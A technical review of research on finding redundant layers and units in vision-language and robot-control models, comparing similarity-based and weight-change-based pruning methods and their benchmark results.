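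To test the ranking, Viespoli and Nanni repeated ten of their deletions in three models with randomly chosen layers or components. They used five image collections and three random selections for each. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for whole-layer deletions.

| Model and deletion | Chosen by input-output similarity | At random |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 4 of 12 layers | −4.2 | −13.3 |
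| SwinV2, 8 of 24 layers | −4.9 | −10.6 |
| DINOv2, 8 of 40 layers | +0.5 | −1.4 |
| DINOv2, 16 of 40 layers | −3.4 | −0.8 |

Across all ten deletions, choosing layers by similarity did better than choosing them at random in 23 of 24 comparisons for ViT-Base and SwinV2. In DINOv2, its average advantage was only 2.1 points and not statistically significant. With 16 layers deleted, random deletion did better on the two image collections that had results. The search had stopped early on the other three because similarity-based deletion reduced accuracy too much, so the remaining two favoured the similarity method.

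Every layer of DINOv2 has an input-output similarity of at least 0.93, so the ranking depends on small differences between layers. Min-max scaling would hide how small they are.

### What carries over to before-after similarity

None of these studies deletes whole layers based on before-after similarity, and Hinostroza and colleagues' review of deletion methods doesn't mention this approach. The review covers methods based on input-output similarity, weight size, estimated or measured effects on the model's errors, and changes in the model's output. The correlations in these studies therefore can't show how well before-after similarity would predict the damage from deleting or reverting a layer.

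Their argument about amplification also applies to reversion. Suppose that in the three-layer example, layer 2 did nothing before fine-tuning and then learned to add 1 to the first number, while the other layers stayed the same.

| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Before-after similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) | 1 |
| After layer 2 | (0, 1, 100) | (1, 1, 100) | 0.99995 |
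| After layer 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (101, 1, 0) | 0.01 |

A redundancy score based on before-after similarity would rate layer 2 almost as dispensable as layer 1, but reverting layer 2 would make every answer wrong. Layer 3, which only amplifies the change, would appear to have adapted the most, as in the earlier two-layer example. Reverting layer 3 would change nothing, but it shouldn't be deleted, because the output head chooses A only if the number has been amplified.

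## Vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) joins a vision transformer to a language model, so it contains both kinds of network from the deletion studies. Comparing a VLM with its original language model is harder than comparing two language models, because the original never processed an image.

### How a VLM is built

LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied VLM, has three parts. Its vision encoder, taken from CLIP, turns an image into 576 vectors, one for each patch. A small network called the connector converts each vector to the length the language model uses for its tokens. The language model, a chat model named Vicuna, has 32 layers that process the 576 image tokens together with the tokens of the user's question, treating both kinds the same way. Vicuna has 6.7 billion of the model's seven billion weights, and the connector has about 0.01 billion.

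VLMs are usually trained in two stages, which *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes for several models. For LLaVA-1.5, the first stage trains only the connector, on 558,000 image-text pairs. The second, visual instruction tuning, trains the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B instead reads image features through extra layers, and its multimodal training never updates the language model's weights, so comparing those weights before and after would show no change.

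### The missing "before" for image tokens

For a word in the user's question, we can record the hidden state at layer 10 in Vicuna and in LLaVA and compare the two. Image tokens have no counterpart in Vicuna, because its vocabulary doesn't contain them and the connector that produces them didn't exist when it was trained. We could feed LLaVA's image tokens to the original Vicuna and compare the hidden states, but a low similarity might only mean that Vicuna wasn't trained to process such input. Three methods avoid this problem.

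One way to compare a language model with the VLM fine-tuned from it is to use only text as the probe set. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) compared two such pairs, including Vicuna and LLaVA, by giving both models in each pair the same written examples of a simple task. The hidden states that represented the task had a cosine similarity of at least 0.89 between each language model and its VLM, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. Much of what the language models computed on text therefore survived fine-tuning.

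A VLM that receives only text still differs from its original language model. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA did worse than Vicuna on identical multiple-choice questions without images. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared five VLMs with text-only reference models and found that the VLMs scored 1.8 to 9.6 points lower on a test of following exact instructions.

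Qwen2.5-VL had the largest of these losses. A version of the same reference model further trained only on text lost nothing on this test. In the late layers, the attention weights that determine which tokens each token attends to had moved about four times as far from the reference in Qwen2.5-VL as in the text-only version. Choi and colleagues made this comparison only for late layers, so it doesn't show whether those layers changed more than early ones. They also warn that a reference model may not be the exact model from which multimodal training started, in which case it would be an unreliable "before".

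Text-only probes can reveal such side effects, but not how the layers learned to handle images. A second option is to run the fine-tuned model on each image and the original language model, which takes only text, on a caption of that image. However, captions leave out much of what an image contains, and any difference in activations could come from the training or from the different inputs.

*See the Text* (2025) avoids losing content by showing the model pictures of text alongside the same text as ordinary tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the distance remaining after the best rotation was high in layers 31 to 35 of the frozen model, while instruction-tuned models had smaller distances in the deeper layers. This distance isn't adjusted for the size of the activations, which usually grows with depth, so it may exaggerate the importance of the last layers.

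The third option is to take the "before" recording from a checkpoint saved after the first training stage. At that point the language model still has its original weights, but it can already process images because a trained connector supplies it with image tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that, averaged over 15 VLMs and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens' hidden states had a meaning that could be expressed in words. Image tokens can be usable without resembling text tokens. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, found that the two occupy clearly different regions inside frozen language models but activate similar weights.

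This is the best option for measuring before-after similarity on image tokens, but it needs two precautions. The first is to give both language models image tokens from the same connector. The connector continues to train in the second stage, so the image tokens would otherwise change before they reach the language model's first layer, and that change would carry into every layer. The second is to check what training the first checkpoint has already had. The base version of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, for example, had already had all its weights trained on 85 million image-text pairs.

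The measured change can depend on whether the activations come from text or image tokens. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) took sparse autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on activations from a vision-language model built on it. The feature directions stayed close to the originals at every layer when this training used only text tokens, but rotated strongly in the early layers when it used image tokens. The autoencoders also left 3.7% of the variation unexplained for image tokens, compared with 0.5% for text.

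Naghashyar and colleagues therefore compared the two models on text tokens. The rotation for image tokens is weak evidence that the early layers changed, because the original autoencoders were trained only on text and would probably have had to adapt to image tokens even if the language model had stayed frozen. Training the autoencoders on the connector-only checkpoint as well would separate the two causes.

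### Comparing images with captions

Palacios and colleagues compared models before and after visual instruction tuning, using questions about images and the same questions with captions in place of the images. They recorded the hidden state of the last token and asked whether prompts that were neighbours in one form were also neighbours in the other. Their measure, information imbalance, is

Δ(A→B) = (2 / N²) × sum of r_i

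N is the number of prompts. For each prompt i, one finds its nearest neighbour in representation A, then sorts the other prompts by their distance from i in representation B. The rank r_i is that neighbour's position in the list. With 1,000 prompts, an average rank of 50 gives an imbalance of 0.1. If the two representations were unrelated, the average rank would be about 500 and the imbalance about 1.

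Unlike CKA, the measure can give different values for Δ(A→B) and Δ(B→A). Suppose representation A encodes an object's colour and shape, while B encodes only its shape. Objects that are close in A have similar shapes, so they are also close in B, and Δ(A→B) is low. Δ(B→A) is higher because objects that are close in B may have different colours and so be far apart in A.

After instruction tuning, images and captions predicted each other's neighbours best in the middle of the network: around layers 6 to 13 of 32 in LLaVA-7B, 8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B and 16 to 22 of 36 in OneVision-4B. The "before" version of LLaVA was the original Vicuna language model with a trained connector.

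A second comparison for LLaVA used the image tokens. The figures below show the imbalance for image and caption tokens at similar depths, averaged over both directions.

| Layers | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 6–17 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 18–32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The late layers already represented images and captions similarly, and tuning hardly affected this. The middle layers improved most. But neither comparison measures how similar a layer's activations are before and after tuning, because each imbalance compares two inputs within one model. If tuning rotated the hidden states of images and captions together, every hidden state would change but the imbalance would stay the same. The late layers of LLaVA may therefore have changed a great deal.

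### Skipping layers for image tokens only

Palacios and colleagues tested which layers image processing depends on by making image tokens skip a range of layers, copying their hidden states unchanged from the start of the range to the end. Text tokens still went through every layer but could not attend to the image tokens within that range. They rescaled performance so that 1 was the normal model's score and 0 was its score without an image.

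When image tokens skipped the first six layers, performance stayed above 0.9. It fell to the level of a model given no image only when they skipped about half the network. Skipping five layers at a time hurt performance most around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in OneVision-4B. On text-only tasks, by contrast, removing a few early layers reduced performance to near chance.

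An early layer can thus be unnecessary for images but essential for text, and a single redundancy score per layer would hide this difference. An average over all tokens would also mostly reflect the image tokens. With LLaVA's 576 image tokens and a 50-token question, 92% of the tokens averaged are image tokens.

Averaging image and text tokens separately can greatly change a layer ranking. *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two selections of the eight layers with the lowest input-output similarity in a 32-layer VLM. With the standard Block Influence score, these were layers 12, 15, 18, 25, 27, 29, 30 and 31. With a version that averaged image and text tokens separately, they were layers 0 to 5, 9 and 31, so only layer 31 was in both sets.

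### Training only the middle layers

Palacios and colleagues then repeated visual instruction tuning, training either only the middle layers of the language model, chosen from the earlier experiments, or only the other layers. The middle layers were 6 to 16 (counting from zero) in LLaVA-7B and 8 to 25 in OneVision-4B. The table gives each result as a percentage of the score after training all layers on the same data.

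| Tests | LLaVA, 6–16 | LLaVA, others | OneVision, 8–25 | OneVision, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Matching images to precise captions | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All 20 tests | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |

In LLaVA, training only 11 middle layers worked better than training only the other 21. The gap was smaller in OneVision, where each set had 18 layers and training the other layers gave slightly better results on both kinds of caption task. OneVision's earlier training on 85 million image-text pairs may explain this, because all of its layers had probably adapted to images already. Training only the middle layers also reduced training time by 14% in LLaVA and 24% in OneVision.

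Both sets of "other" layers include the early layers as well as the late ones, so this comparison alone doesn't show that late layers are a poor choice. In a further test on both models, training eight consecutive layers worked best when they were in the early to middle part of the model.

Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result with Bunny-Llama-3-8B-V, a VLM with 32 language layers. They trained LoRA corrections in eight layers at a time and averaged the scores on ten visual tests.

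| How they chose the eight layers | Layers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0, 4, 8, 12, 18, 22, 26, 30 | 61.78 |
| Largest relative weight change | 0, 2, 9, 12, 23–26 | 61.45 |
| Lowest input-output similarity, image and text separate | 0–5, 9, 31 | 60.97 |
| Lower middle | 8–15 | 60.50 |
| Lowest layers | 0–7 | 60.24 |
| Lowest input-output similarity, standard | 12, 15, 18, 25, 27, 29–31 | 60.18 |
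| Upper middle | 16–23 | 59.54 |
| Last layers | 24–31 | 57.26 |
| All layers, for comparison | 0–31 | 62.18 |

Training the last eight layers gave the worst result, although hidden states in language models usually change most there. Choosing layers by weight change did much better and came within 0.4 points of using evenly spaced layers. Half of the layers it chose were in the first part of the network, so the layers whose weights changed most in this model were not simply the late ones. The result agrees with CLIPFit's freezing test, in which the component that changed most was also a good one to train. Even spacing is simpler, though, because it requires no measurement.

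Wang and colleagues also reverted blocks of eight layers in LLaVA to their Vicuna weights. On questions about scanned documents, the full model's perplexity was 30.55. It rose to 38.49 when they reverted layers 0 to 7 and to 32.35 for layers 8 to 15, but fell to 16.47 for layers 16 to 23 and 17.47 for layers 24 to 31. On questions about book covers, reverting any of the four blocks lowered perplexity slightly. Reverting all 32 layers raised perplexity to 175.10 on the document questions and 80.75 on the book cover questions, so many of the updates were necessary, though those of any one late block were not.

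These results are a good reason not to favour late layers in VLMs merely because they change most in language models. It is still unclear whether ranking layers by before-after similarity would work, because none of these experiments measured that similarity. The late layers may have changed most without helping much, or other layers may have changed more. LLaVA's connector-only and instruction-tuned checkpoints are both public, so researchers could measure the similarity between them, with separate scores for image and text tokens, and then train the same number of layers from each ranking.

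### INTERLACE

Studies that delete layers from VLMs have mostly used input-output similarity to choose which layers to remove. Deleting layers this way often leaves a language model usable without retraining, but VLMs seem to be more fragile. Wang and colleagues deleted at most four of LLaVA's 32 layers because performance collapsed beyond that.

Madinei, Solgi and colleagues (2025), in *INTERLACE*, combine deletion with a particular pattern of retraining:

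1. For every three consecutive layers, measure the cosine similarity between the hidden state entering the first and the one leaving the third.
2. Take the triplet with the highest similarity, then the next highest that doesn't overlap with it, and so on.
3. In each chosen triplet, compare the first two layers. Delete the one with the higher input-output similarity and mark the other for training.
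4. Freeze the third layer, along with every layer outside the chosen triplets.
5. Train the marked layers briefly.

The frozen layers are meant to keep the model from drifting, because each trained layer has to produce hidden states that the frozen layer after it can use. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing 25% of the 36 language layers means deleting nine and training nine others. Training used about 240,000 examples, 1% of a public collection, and took around six hours.

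The main result is that the shortened model kept 88.9% of performance on 12 tests. That figure compares it with an unpruned model whose last nine layers had received the same training, and it limits answers to 50 tokens. Other comparisons give different percentages:

| Answer limit | Original | Unpruned but retrained | INTERLACE | Share of original | Share of retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
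| 50 tokens | 77.8 | 80.5 | 71.6 | 92% | 89% |
| 16,384 tokens | 84.3 | 81.6 | 72.7 | 86% | 89% |

Retraining improved the unpruned model's performance when answers had to be short but reduced it when the model had room to reason. The supplement to *INTERLACE* suggests that training taught the model to answer more concisely. The 86% figure is the relevant one for someone using the original model without a tight answer limit.

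### What selection and retraining each contributed

Madinei and colleagues repeated the experiment with other ways of choosing which nine layers to delete and which nine to train. They kept the training data the same, and the scores below come from evaluations that allowed long answers.

| Choice of layers | Average score |
|---|---|
| INTERLACE | 72.7 |
| Highest single-layer similarity, training the next layer | 71.7 |
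| INTERLACE's triplets, always deleting the first layer | 69.1 |
| Random | 62.1 |
| Most similar consecutive block, training the block after it | 47.9 |

INTERLACE beat random deletion by 10.6 points, so retraining alone does not explain its result. But most of that advantage did not depend on triplets, since ranking layers individually came within a point of the full method. Deleting a consecutive block was 14 points worse than random deletion, even though the block was chosen by similarity, so the arrangement of the deleted layers mattered even more. On one general test of image understanding, the model with the block deleted scored 8.3%, compared with 70.5% for INTERLACE.

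The random version changed which layers were trained as well as which were deleted, so we can't attribute the full 10.6 points to a better choice of layers to delete. A clearer test would delete random layers but keep INTERLACE's pattern of trained and frozen neighbours. Madinei and colleagues also don't report INTERLACE's score before retraining, so we don't know how much retraining contributed. Retraining can lower the score. Under the 50-token limit, a different deletion method scored 48.6 without retraining and 46.0 with it.

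In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) shrank three VLMs by 15% by deleting layers with low Block Influence. Without retraining, the models kept 72%, 89% and 90% of their original performance. At this level of compression, training only the connector brought all three above 95%. A connector has at most about 20 million weights, so retraining so few weights can hide large differences in how much damage the deletion did.

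The damage also varied by task. In LLaVA, the 15% deletion lowered accuracy on visual mathematics from 26.7% to 14.8%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions from many university subjects fell only from 35.1% to 32.7%. Huang and colleagues found that deleting layers generally did the most harm to reasoning and to answers the model had to write out, much as Men and colleagues had seen with summaries.

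INTERLACE's choice of region is surprising given the layer-skipping results. Input-output similarity in Qwen3-VL was highest around layers 15 to 25, so these layers looked most redundant. OneVision-4B's language model is also from the Qwen3 family and has 36 layers, but skipping layers around 16 did the most damage to its use of images. The two models had different multimodal training, and skipping five layers in a row is harsher than deleting single layers and retraining their neighbours. Still, layers can make small changes to the hidden state in the region where a VLM combines images with text. *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that local similarity scores often lead to the deletion of layers where representations go through an important transition.

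With 25% of its layers removed, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the first token of its answer 1.18 times as fast. The supplement also gives a speed-up of 1.81 times for whole answers. Removing a quarter of the layers can't by itself make a model more than 1.33 times as fast, so shorter answers probably account for much of the difference.

### Separate rankings for mathematics and other inputs

Ranking layers separately for each kind of task might help if their contributions differ between tasks. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* tests this on the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. It uses 5,000 runs to rank layers for mathematics and 4,000 to rank them for other inputs. A mixed ranking combines both sets of scores, with 70% of the weight on the non-mathematical ones.

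The study deletes 10%, 25% or 40% of the layers, always keeping the first and last, and then retrains each model with LoRA on 200,000 examples. It describes three regimes:

- **Up to about 15% deleted:** the choice of layers matters most.
- **From 15% to 32%:** the methods converge as damage accumulates.
- **Above 32%:** the spacing of the deletions matters more than the ranking.

The boundaries at 15% and 32% are rough guesses because the study tested only three levels of deletion. The table gives the 4-billion-weight model's average accuracy on two mathematics tests, then on four general tests of image understanding. CKA here compares neighbouring layers within one model. The spaced method is a simplified version of INTERLACE.

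| Ranking | 10% deleted | 25% deleted | 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 44.1 / 78.0 | 20.8 / 76.7 | 10.1 / 67.2 |
| Other inputs | 44.5 / 76.8 | 23.6 / 75.2 | 11.4 / 64.5 |
| Mixed | 43.8 / 78.6 | 22.2 / 75.0 | 8.9 / 64.8 |
| CKA | 51.3 / 76.8 | 17.2 / 56.7 | 4.9 / 44.1 |
| Spaced | 38.4 / 72.1 | 17.4 / 61.3 | 15.1 / 60.7 |
| Random | 47.0 / 74.2 | 16.8 / 58.6 | 6.9 / 55.3 |
| None deleted, retrained | 54.5 / 79.0 | – | – |

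On mathematics, the methods do converge at 25%, but only because they all perform badly, with even the best ranking keeping less than half of the retrained model's accuracy. At 40%, the spaced method was ahead, as expected in the third regime, but it got only 15.1% of answers correct. In the smaller model, no method got more than about 5% right at that level.

The results on the general tests don't fit the three regimes. The gap between the best and worst methods grew from 6 points with 10% of layers deleted to 20 points at 25% and 23 at 40%, so the choice of layers mattered more as deletions increased. At 40%, the mathematics ranking still beat the spaced method by more than six points. The point at which the ranking stops mattering therefore depends on the task, and these experiments didn't reach it for general image understanding.

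The evidence for separate rankings is also weak. With 10% deleted, the mathematics ranking was best for mathematics in the smaller model, at 36.2% compared with 32.3% for the ranking from other inputs. In the larger model the two rankings were nearly equal, and both did worse than CKA and random deletion. With 25% deleted, the ranking from other inputs was better for mathematics in both models. In the larger model, the mathematics ranking was better on the general tests at every deletion level.

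The study measures losses against the original model, so some of the apparent damage comes from retraining. The clearest case is the left-out fifth general test, on reading charts, where the larger model fell from 84.0% to 35.1% after retraining with no layers deleted. With 10% of its layers deleted by the mixed ranking, it scored 35.0%, so the deletion itself had almost no effect on the score.

The rival methods may also have been at a disadvantage. The CKA scores came from only nine averaged activation vectors, one for each type of prompt. With nine inputs and 2,560 dimensions, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote gives a CKA of 0.996 even for unrelated activations. The spaced method used the same nine vectors and left out INTERLACE's pattern of trained and frozen layers, so its poor scores at 10% and 25% are weak evidence about the original method.

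## Robot-control models built from vision-language models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model (VLM) that developers have trained further to control a robot. It takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and outputs the robot's next movements. OpenVLA, an open model with about seven billion weights, is based on Prismatic, a VLM that joins Llama-2-7B to two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 from Google's PaliGemma. π0.5 has an 18-layer language model and a second 18-layer network, the action expert, which produces the movements.

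VLAs are well suited to before-and-after comparisons because the parent VLM is often public and the VLA usually keeps its layers in the same order. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a test of models that drive cars, relies on this to measure how far two driving models have drifted from their parents at each layer. The parent could already process images, so image tokens have meaningful activations from before fine-tuning to compare against, which they lacked in LLaVA. Controlling a robot is also very different from describing a picture, and success is easy to judge because the robot either completes the task or doesn't.

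Most of the studies use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its four suites have ten tasks each. Spatial varies the layout of the objects, Object varies the objects, Goal varies what the robot has to do in one scene, and Long contains tasks with many steps. The score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. Small errors matter more here than in a multiple-choice test, because each movement changes the next camera image.

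A model can score highly on LIBERO without understanding much language. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* gave empty instructions to OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. The model succeeded in 96% of attempts on Object, where it can tell the task from the scene, but in only 12% on Goal. The paper also cites tests in which small changes to the objects' positions reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero.

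### Measuring change in the weights

The most direct test of whether change during fine-tuning identifies dispensable parts comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They compared OpenVLA and π0.5 with their parent VLMs using relative weight change:

change = ||W_VLA − W_VLM|| / ||W_VLM||

They calculated this for each attention head and each MLP channel. A channel is one of the MLP's internal units, together with its input and output weights.

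This score needs no probe set, and changes in lower layers can't raise a layer's score. But the score doesn't show how a change affects the model's output. A large change to a channel that is almost never active can have no effect, while a small change to a channel that is active on every input can have a large one.

Dividing by the original size also gives higher scores to units that started small. If two channels with original sizes of 0.2 and 2 both change by 0.1, their scores are 0.5 and 0.05. The units with the highest scores may therefore be those that contributed little before fine-tuning.

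In OpenVLA's language model, the weights changed most in the first layer (layer 0) and the last eight, while layers 1 to 23 stayed relatively stable. DINOv2 changed mostly in its early layers and SigLIP in its later ones. The connector's layers changed more the closer they were to the language model.

π0.5 had a different profile. Attention in its language model changed least in the first layer, most in layers 1 to 9, and slightly less from layer 10 onward. One possible reason is that π0.5's action expert reads from the language model at every layer, so the training signal doesn't have to travel down from the top. In its vision encoder, attention changed little, but the MLPs changed strongly in layers 3 to 15 and in the last two.

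### Removing the most or the least changed parts

Zhang and colleagues then removed heads or channels from one part of the model at a time, either the most changed or the least changed, without retraining. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Spatial, where the full OpenVLA scored 84.7% and the full π0.5 scored 98.8%.

| Part of the model | Share removed | Most changed removed | Least changed removed |
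|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, language model heads | 12.5% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, language model channels | 20% | 72.0% | 2.7% |
| OpenVLA, DINOv2 heads | 12.5% | 1.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA, DINOv2 channels | 20% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, SigLIP heads | 12.5% | 83.4% | 80.7% |
| OpenVLA, SigLIP channels | 20% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| OpenVLA, connector channels | 30% | 0.0% | 54.0% |
| π0.5, language model heads | 20% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
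| π0.5, language model channels | 50% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| π0.5, vision heads | 20% | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| π0.5, vision channels | 50% | 95.0% | 15.0% |

In eight of the 11 comparisons, the model did better without its most changed units than without its least changed ones. OpenVLA lost only 0.4 points when the most changed eighth of its language model's heads were removed, so whatever fine-tuning had added to those heads was not needed for these tasks. Deleting the units that fine-tuning changed least would have ruined both models. This fits Nepal and colleagues' finding that a language model's critical layers were already critical before further training.

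In a separate run, OpenVLA scored 76.3% without the most changed fifth of the language model's channels, 12.2% without a random fifth and 1.5% without the least changed fifth. The most changed channels were therefore much less important than average, and the least changed ones were more important.

The change itself may not explain this. If the most changed channels already had small weights, removing channels with small weights might have worked just as well. Zhang and colleagues don't report a ranking of channels by original weight size, which would separate the two explanations.

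The rule also fails in some parts of the model. In DINOv2, the most changed heads were indispensable but the most changed channels were not. With either ranking, removing 20% of the connector's channels did little harm, but removing 50% reduced success to zero. SigLIP hardly seems to matter in OpenVLA, which still succeeded in 70% of attempts with all of SigLIP's MLP channels removed. Anyone applying the method to a new model would have to test which end of the ranking to remove in each part.

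The scores for π0.5 are all multiples of five, which suggests they come from few attempts. But most of the gaps are too large to be due to chance, and a test of π0.5's predecessor, π0, on another set of simulated tasks, RoboTwin 2.0, gave a similar result. Across five tasks, the full π0 model averaged 56.0%, compared with 47.4% when the most changed 10% of its language model's channels were removed and 10.6% when the least changed 10% were removed.

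### Removing units from several parts at once

Zhang and colleagues used these results to design a joint pruning scheme. It removes the most changed units, except among OpenVLA's DINOv2 heads and SigLIP channels, where it removes the least changed ones, and it leaves the connector intact. They report that removing 12% to 30% of the weights preserves about 90% of the model's performance. The detailed results, averaged over all four LIBERO suites, support this only for the lighter pruning settings.

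| Model and setting | Weights removed | Success | Share of full model's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, light | 12% | 70.4% | 92% |
| OpenVLA, moderate | 17% | 62.3% | 81% |
| OpenVLA, aggressive | 24% | 52.5% | 69% |
| π0.5, light | 17% | 93.3% | 96% |
| π0.5, moderate | 22% | 89.0% | 92% |
| π0.5, aggressive | 31% | 82.1% | 85% |

The joint scheme did much better than standard pruning methods that also skip retraining. With OpenVLA shrunk to the same size as in the moderate setting, the scheme scored 70.5% on Spatial and 39.0% on Long. LLM-Pruner, which estimates how much each group of weights affects the model's errors, scored 23.4% and 1.0%. However, Zhang and colleagues chose which units to remove from each part after seeing how similar removals affected LIBERO scores, so the scheme might do less well on tasks not used to design it.

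### Comparing activations

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* compares the activations, rather than the weights, of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT on the same images. Their cosine similarity is above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, then falls gradually from 0.997 at layer 16 to 0.980 at layer 28. In the last layer, it is between 0.917 and 0.938, depending on the suite. Similarity is also slightly lower in the first layer (layer 0), at 0.970 to 0.989, because the two models embed their inputs differently.

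The paper concludes that fine-tuning reshapes the final third of the network. Both models it compares had already been fine-tuned for robot control, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of switching from movement tokens to continuous movements, not the effect of turning a VLM into a VLA. Four OFT models trained on different suites were more similar to each other in the last layer (0.973 to 0.992) than those two models were, so the new output format probably changed the late layers more than the choice of tasks did.

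The paper also argues that the late layers hold the movements OFT has learned, which are tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The similarity comparison alone can't establish this, because a layer can change a lot without holding those movements.

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts from the parent VLM, using CKA to compare matching layers of the VLM, the VLA trained from it, and the same VLA after fine-tuning on LIBERO, with separate scores for image and text tokens. In π0.5, the text representations changed most, whereas in OpenVLA they were largely preserved and the image representations changed more. Shi and colleagues averaged the scores over all layers, so the comparison doesn't rank them.

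They also tested which tokens the models use while generating movements. When they stopped π0.5 from attending to the instruction at that stage, its success rate hardly changed on Spatial, Object and Goal but fell from 93.5% to 39.0% on Long. The same intervention reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero on all four suites. So π0.5 could generate movements on three suites without direct access to the tokens that had changed most, while OpenVLA depended on tokens that had changed little.

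This is only a rough test of whether change indicates importance, because the instruction can also affect the robot's movements indirectly, through image tokens that have already taken in information from the text. When Shi and colleagues blocked that exchange in π0.5, the model's success rate on Goal fell from 96.0% to 11.5%.

### Deleting layers before fine-tuning

Other researchers delete whole layers from a general-purpose vision-language-action model (VLA) and fine-tune the rest on the robot's tasks. They usually choose which layers to delete by measuring how similar each layer's output is to its input, rather than how similar its activations are before and after fine-tuning.

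Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think*, select layers as follows:

1. Run the VLA on a sample of training episodes and calculate CKA between each layer and the one before it.
2. Group neighbouring layers whose CKA is above a threshold.
3. Keep the first layer of each group, and delete the layers with the highest CKA from the rest.
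4. Fine-tune the shortened model in the usual way.

The method was tested on π0, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 and the much smaller SmolVLA. After fine-tuning, the shortened π0 averaged 93.9% success on LIBERO, compared with 94.6% for the full model. The drop was larger on LIBERO's Long tasks, from 90.0% to 86.4%. Shortening π0 reduced its training time from 15.5 hours to 11.2. The shortened GR00T-N1.5 averaged about 93% on LIBERO, compared with 93.9% for the full model.

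The main π0 result seems to come from deleting six of the model's 18 layers. The paper's table lists six deleted layers by number, and deleting six fits the reduction in size from 3.5 to 2.7 billion weights. However, the same table gives the total removed as 12, and the project's web page advertises the removal of up to two thirds of the layers.

With only a tenth of the LIBERO training data, the shortened π0 scored 84.6%, compared with 77.7% for the full model. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a smaller model is less prone to overfitting. On ten tasks with real robots, GR00T-N1.5 averaged 73.5% before shortening and about 75% after, but changes on individual tasks ranged from a 15-point loss to a 20-point gain.

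### Removing every second layer

In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed every second layer of OpenVLA's language model without measuring similarity. They then trained the remaining 16 layers as an OpenVLA-OFT model on LIBERO, and trained the full model for the same number of steps.

| Language layers kept | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
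| All 32 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 95.6% | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 16 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 98.3% |
| First and last only | 97.2% | 99.0% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 95.1% |

Much of the gain from 95.0% to 98.3% comes from the Long suite, where the full model did comparatively badly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* gives OpenVLA-OFT's published average as 97.1%, so part of the improvement may reflect a weak baseline. Even so, a model with two language layers matched one with 32, which is strong evidence that LIBERO doesn't need a deep language model. Each suite has only ten tasks, and telling ten familiar instructions apart takes little understanding of language.

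The vision encoders were much harder to shorten. Removing half of their layers cut OpenVLA-OFT's total size by only 3.6%, but average success fell to 83.9% after the same training. In π0.5, success was 62.4% when two vision layers were kept, 26.2% when two action-expert layers were kept, and 91.0% when two language layers were kept. The language result slightly overstates how much was removed, because the action expert still reads from every language layer, so Sun and colleagues had to keep about a quarter of each removed layer's weights.

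They also compared ways of choosing which language layers to remove from π0.5. Their own score, GateProbe, multiplies a layer's update by the gradient of the training error to estimate how much the error would change without that update. With nine of 18 layers removed, selecting layers by GateProbe reached 94.0%, removing every second layer reached 93.3%, and removing the layers with the highest input-output similarity reached 90.2%. With only two layers left, GateProbe reached 92.2% and the similarity method reached 81.9%.

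The GateProbe score kept layers 0 and 5, near the start of the network, while the similarity score kept the last two, which rotate the hidden state more. In *AutoPruner*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) bypassed one layer at a time and measured how far the robot's planned movements shifted. Some layers strongly affected the movements even though their activations closely resembled those of their neighbours, so similarity can miss a layer's effect on movement.

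### Does recovery show that a layer was redundant?

Sun and colleagues argue that if a shortened model regains its success after training, the removed layers were "not essential for the evaluated task distribution". Zhang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that if a model needs retraining after parts of it are removed, those parts were probably not redundant. Retraining may have taught the remaining parts to do what the removed parts did.

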